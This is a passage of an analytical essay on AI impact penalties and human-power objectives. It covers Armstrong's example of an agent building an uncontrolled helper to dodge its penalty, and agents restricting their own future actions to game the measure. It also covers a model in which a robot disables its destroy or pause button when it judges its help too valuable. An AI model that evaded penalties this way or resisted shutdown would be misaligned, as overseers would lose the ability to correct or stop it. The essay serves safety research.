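It would matter less if designers could be sure the robot's objective was right, because a robot that correctly values people's abilities has a reason not to misuse the spare key. But designers want to limit an AI's power largely in case they got its objective wrong. A robot that is mistaken about a peanut allergy spoils one person's dinner, but the same mistake would be a disaster if the robot controlled the city's food supply.

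One remedy is to penalize the robot's gains along with the person's losses. In the workshop, the copy of the key would raise the robot's attainable value for the person's task from 8 to 10, for a penalty of 2λ. But the remedy also penalizes abilities the robot needs to be useful, and it still misses power that doesn't raise the robot's own attainable value, as with the coded lock.

Heitzig and Potham's appendix sketches another idea that may work better, in which the robot assumes a small chance that it will become corrupted and from then on try to reduce people's power. If the robot put that chance at 5%, and a corrupted robot with a spare key could cause the person a loss of 8, then cutting the key would have an expected loss of 0.4. An ordinary penalty on losses would include this, without separately measuring the robot's power. The robot would need to predict what a hostile version of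 itself could do with each new ability, which is difficult, and the appendix does not test the idea.

### A helper that the penalty doesn't count

An agent may also be able to avoid a penalty by building another machine. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. An agent in a gridworld earns reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its impact penalty depends on how well the agent itself could get a robot onto a red button, which is eight steps away at the start. If the discount factor is 0.9, that ability is initially worth 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

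The short route to the blue button passes beside the red one, where the agent's measured ability to press the red button would be 0.9. A penalty on gains in this ability therefore makes the agent take a long detour. But the agent can also build a second robot from nearby parts and send it down the short route. The agent itself is still eight steps from the red button, so its measured ability hasn't changed and the penalty is zero.

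This works only if the agent gives up some control. If the agent could order the helper to turn toward the red button, it would have a quick way of getting a robot there, and the penalty would count that. The agent therefore builds a helper that won't take such orders. The helper doesn't need to be intelligent, since a boulder rolling in the right direction would do.

How far the helper can go depends on the baseline and on the kind of penalty:

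- If the baseline restarts at every step, the agent builds the helper, programs it to wait two turns and then does nothing forever. Doing nothing never brings a penalty under this baseline, so the helper is free to do anything.
- If the baseline runs from the start and the penalty counts gains, the helper can pass the red button but can't press it without a penalty, because the agent could then earn the red-button reward just by waiting. The penalty has weakened from "don't become able to press it" to "don't press it".
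- If the baseline runs from the start and the penalty counts losses, it holds up much better. An agent that gives its own legs to an independent helper can no longer reach the red button, and the penalty counts that loss.

AUP's penalty on gains is meant to keep an agent from becoming powerful, so helpers weaken its most important protection. Armstrong attributes this to a more general fault, which is that the penalty measures what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. For example, an agent that disabled its ability to turn while walking could go straight past the red button without any helper.

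A penalty based on other people's abilities avoids much of this, because it applies no matter who causes the loss. If a helper takes the workshop key, the person's attainable value falls from 8 to 0, just as if the robot had taken it. However, three conditions have to hold.

The penalty has to use a baseline in which the robot has done nothing since the start, or else simulate each action's later effects. Otherwise, the robot can avoid the penalty by switching on a helper that takes the key tomorrow. The key is still there when today's penalty is calculated, and tomorrow's baseline starts with the helper already on, so the robot incurs no penalty if it does nothing while the helper takes the key.

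The estimate of the person's value also has to account for the helper. In the kitchen, the considerate agent's value functions describe how well the next cook usually does. If nobody has ever cooked with a second robot in the room, those functions won't reflect what that robot is about to do.

Finally, the estimate has to use a realistic model of the person. If it assumes that people always follow the best plan for their goal, a helper could leave the person alone while they followed that plan exactly, then lock the door at their first mistake. The person's measured ability would stay at 8, though a real person would soon be locked out. Heitzig and Potham's individual power is less vulnerable to this because it includes people's mistakes.

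Even under all three conditions, the penalty limits only the harm the helper does to people, so the helper can still gain power that doesn't harm anyone yet.

### Many small losses

Suppose the robot can take 100 steps, each of which earns it a reward of 1 and reduces the person's attainable value by 0.5. At λ = 1, each step scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the robot takes all of them and the person loses 50. The penalty counts every loss correctly, but it is no larger for the last loss, which may leave the person with nothing, than for the first. Raising λ doesn't produce a moderate outcome, because the robot takes all 100 steps when λ is below 2 and none when it is above 2.

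The designer can limit the total or make further losses more expensive. With a limit of 5 on the person's total loss, the robot stops after ten steps. If the penalty is instead 0.1 times the square of the total loss, $n$ steps score

$$n - 0.1\,(0.5n)^2 = n - 0.025n^2$$

This is highest at $n$ = 20, where the person has lost 10. Both remedies need a fixed baseline. If the baseline restarted at every step, each loss would be penalized like the first, at only 0.025, and the robot would again take all 100 steps. Heitzig and Potham's limit on long-term power can use a fixed baseline.

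Their main formula already penalizes later losses of power more heavily. If its exponents are 1, it scores a person with $I$ bits of power at $-2^{-I}$ at each moment. Going from 6 bits to 5 lowers the score by 1/64, while going from 1 bit to 0 lowers it by 1/2. The formula therefore protects a person's last choice well, but someone with many options could lose most of them while the robot's score drops only slightly.

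Limiting each agent separately doesn't help much when many agents affect the same person. Suppose 100 companies each run a robot that reduces the same person's ability to achieve their goals by 0.5. Every robot stays well within a limit of 5, but the person loses 50 in total. Penalties can also miss the loss completely if they compare each robot's action with doing nothing. Suppose two robots would each take the workshop key if the other didn't. Each can correctly calculate that the person would be no better off if it did nothing, so both penalties are zero even though the person can't work.

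A related worry is gradual disempowerment. In a 2025 position paper that Heitzig and Potham cite, Kulveit and colleagues argue that a gradual loss of human power is an existential risk. This loss could happen without any AI system attempting a takeover. For example, a company might hand its hiring to an AI system because its competitors had done so, and each such decision could look harmless compared with what would have happened anyway.

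People would also choose many of these changes themselves. If they order AI systems to take over one job after another, a penalty whose baseline treats following orders as normal counts none of the resulting loss.

The best available reply is to measure all the systems against a common baseline in which none of them has acted, and to set a single limit on their combined effect. That would cover both the 100 robots and the two that want the same key. It would also require companies to share information and agree on how much of the limit each may use. A designer can't write such an agreement into one robot's objective, so regulators or the companies together would have to make it.

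### Pause buttons and destroy buttons

An off-switch is the most direct protection against an AI that takes too much control. Heitzig and Potham examine whether a robot that tries to increase human power would leave its off-switch working. In their model, the robot can enable or disable two buttons. One pauses it until someone presses the button again, and the other destroys it. A person has $y$ bits of power while the robot is helping and only $x$ bits while it is paused or destroyed.

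An enabled pause button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because they can now choose whether the robot is paused or running. An enabled destroy button adds another bit. The robot weighs these gains against the power people would lose by pressing the buttons. It assumes that the person pauses it with probability $p$ at each step and destroys it with probability $q$.

For most values of these numbers, the robot enables the pause button, which would stop its help temporarily, and disables the destroy button, which would end its help permanently. It also disables the pause button if it expects people to press it too often or if its help is too valuable. In the earlier version, Heitzig and Potham note that a robot that considers itself very empowering might disable the pause button.

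With $y$ = 100, $x$ = 90 and γ = 0.99, they report that the robot enables the pause button if $p$ is below about 1/11. That figure is doubtful. The proof scores $y$ bits using a power of $y$, although the paper's own definitions give $-2^{-y}$ when the exponents are 1. With the definitions, and with $d = y - x$ for the number of bits the robot's help is worth, the condition becomes

$$p < \frac{1}{\gamma\,(2^d - 1)}$$

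For $d$ = 10, the threshold is about 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 11. The same correction gives a threshold for the destroy button, shown here for a person who hardly ever pauses the robot:

| What the robot's help is worth | Enables the pause button if $p$ is below | Also enables the destroy button if $q$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit (twice as many goals) | any value | 0.17% |
| 3 bits | 14% | 0.03% |
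| 5 bits | 3.3% | 0.008% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

The general conclusion still holds after the correction, but the robot is much less willing to be paused than the published figure suggests. The more useful the robot is, the lower the expected rate of use at which it disables the button. Even a robot whose help was worth nothing would disable the destroy button if it expected a person to press it more than about 0.5% of the time, because a destroyed robot could no longer offer people a choice of buttons.

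Heitzig and Potham argue that the refusal isn't clearly undesirable, because the robot refuses only when this leaves people with more power overall. They could add that a pause button gives people most of the protection of a destroy button, since a pause can last as long as people want. But in their model, the robot accepts the pause button because it expects pauses to be short or infrequent. If its help is worth more than 1 bit and it expects people to keep it paused nearly all the time, it disables that button too.

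The case against the refusal is stronger because the robot bases its decision on its own estimate of how useful it is, and people are most likely to want to destroy it when that estimate is wrong. The model leaves this situation out, because $p$ and $q$ are fixed and don't depend on whether the robot is working properly. A robot that estimates its help is worth 5 bits, but is making people worse off, will disable the button when they need it.

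The model also counts the ability to destroy the robot as one more choice, worth the same 1 bit as a choice between two hobbies. But if the robot starts to take away people's other choices, destroying it may be the only way to protect those choices. People who have the plans may then be able to build a corrected replacement. If the model allowed for this, the robot would have less reason to refuse.

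*The shutdown problem* points out that many goals give an agent a reason to prevent shutdown. Increasing human power is one of them. A robot that is penalized only for losses of human power has a similar incentive if its baseline is a world in which it keeps helping, because switching it off would leave people with less power than in that baseline.

Other designs don't let the robot weigh its off-switch against the good it expects to do. Nayebi's ranking puts the off-switch ahead of the task, however useful the task is. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes the goal itself. The new training signal scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected any updates. An agent gains nothing by resisting an update, because its score is calculated as if the update hadn't happened. *Corrigibility Transformation* reports that, in tests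 on navigation puzzles and on language models that write code, systems with such goals accepted shutdown and changes to their goals, and still performed well when no update came.

Either approach could be combined with a measure of human power. The robot would use the measure to choose among ways of helping, but people's ability to switch it off would no longer depend on how useful it estimates itself to be.
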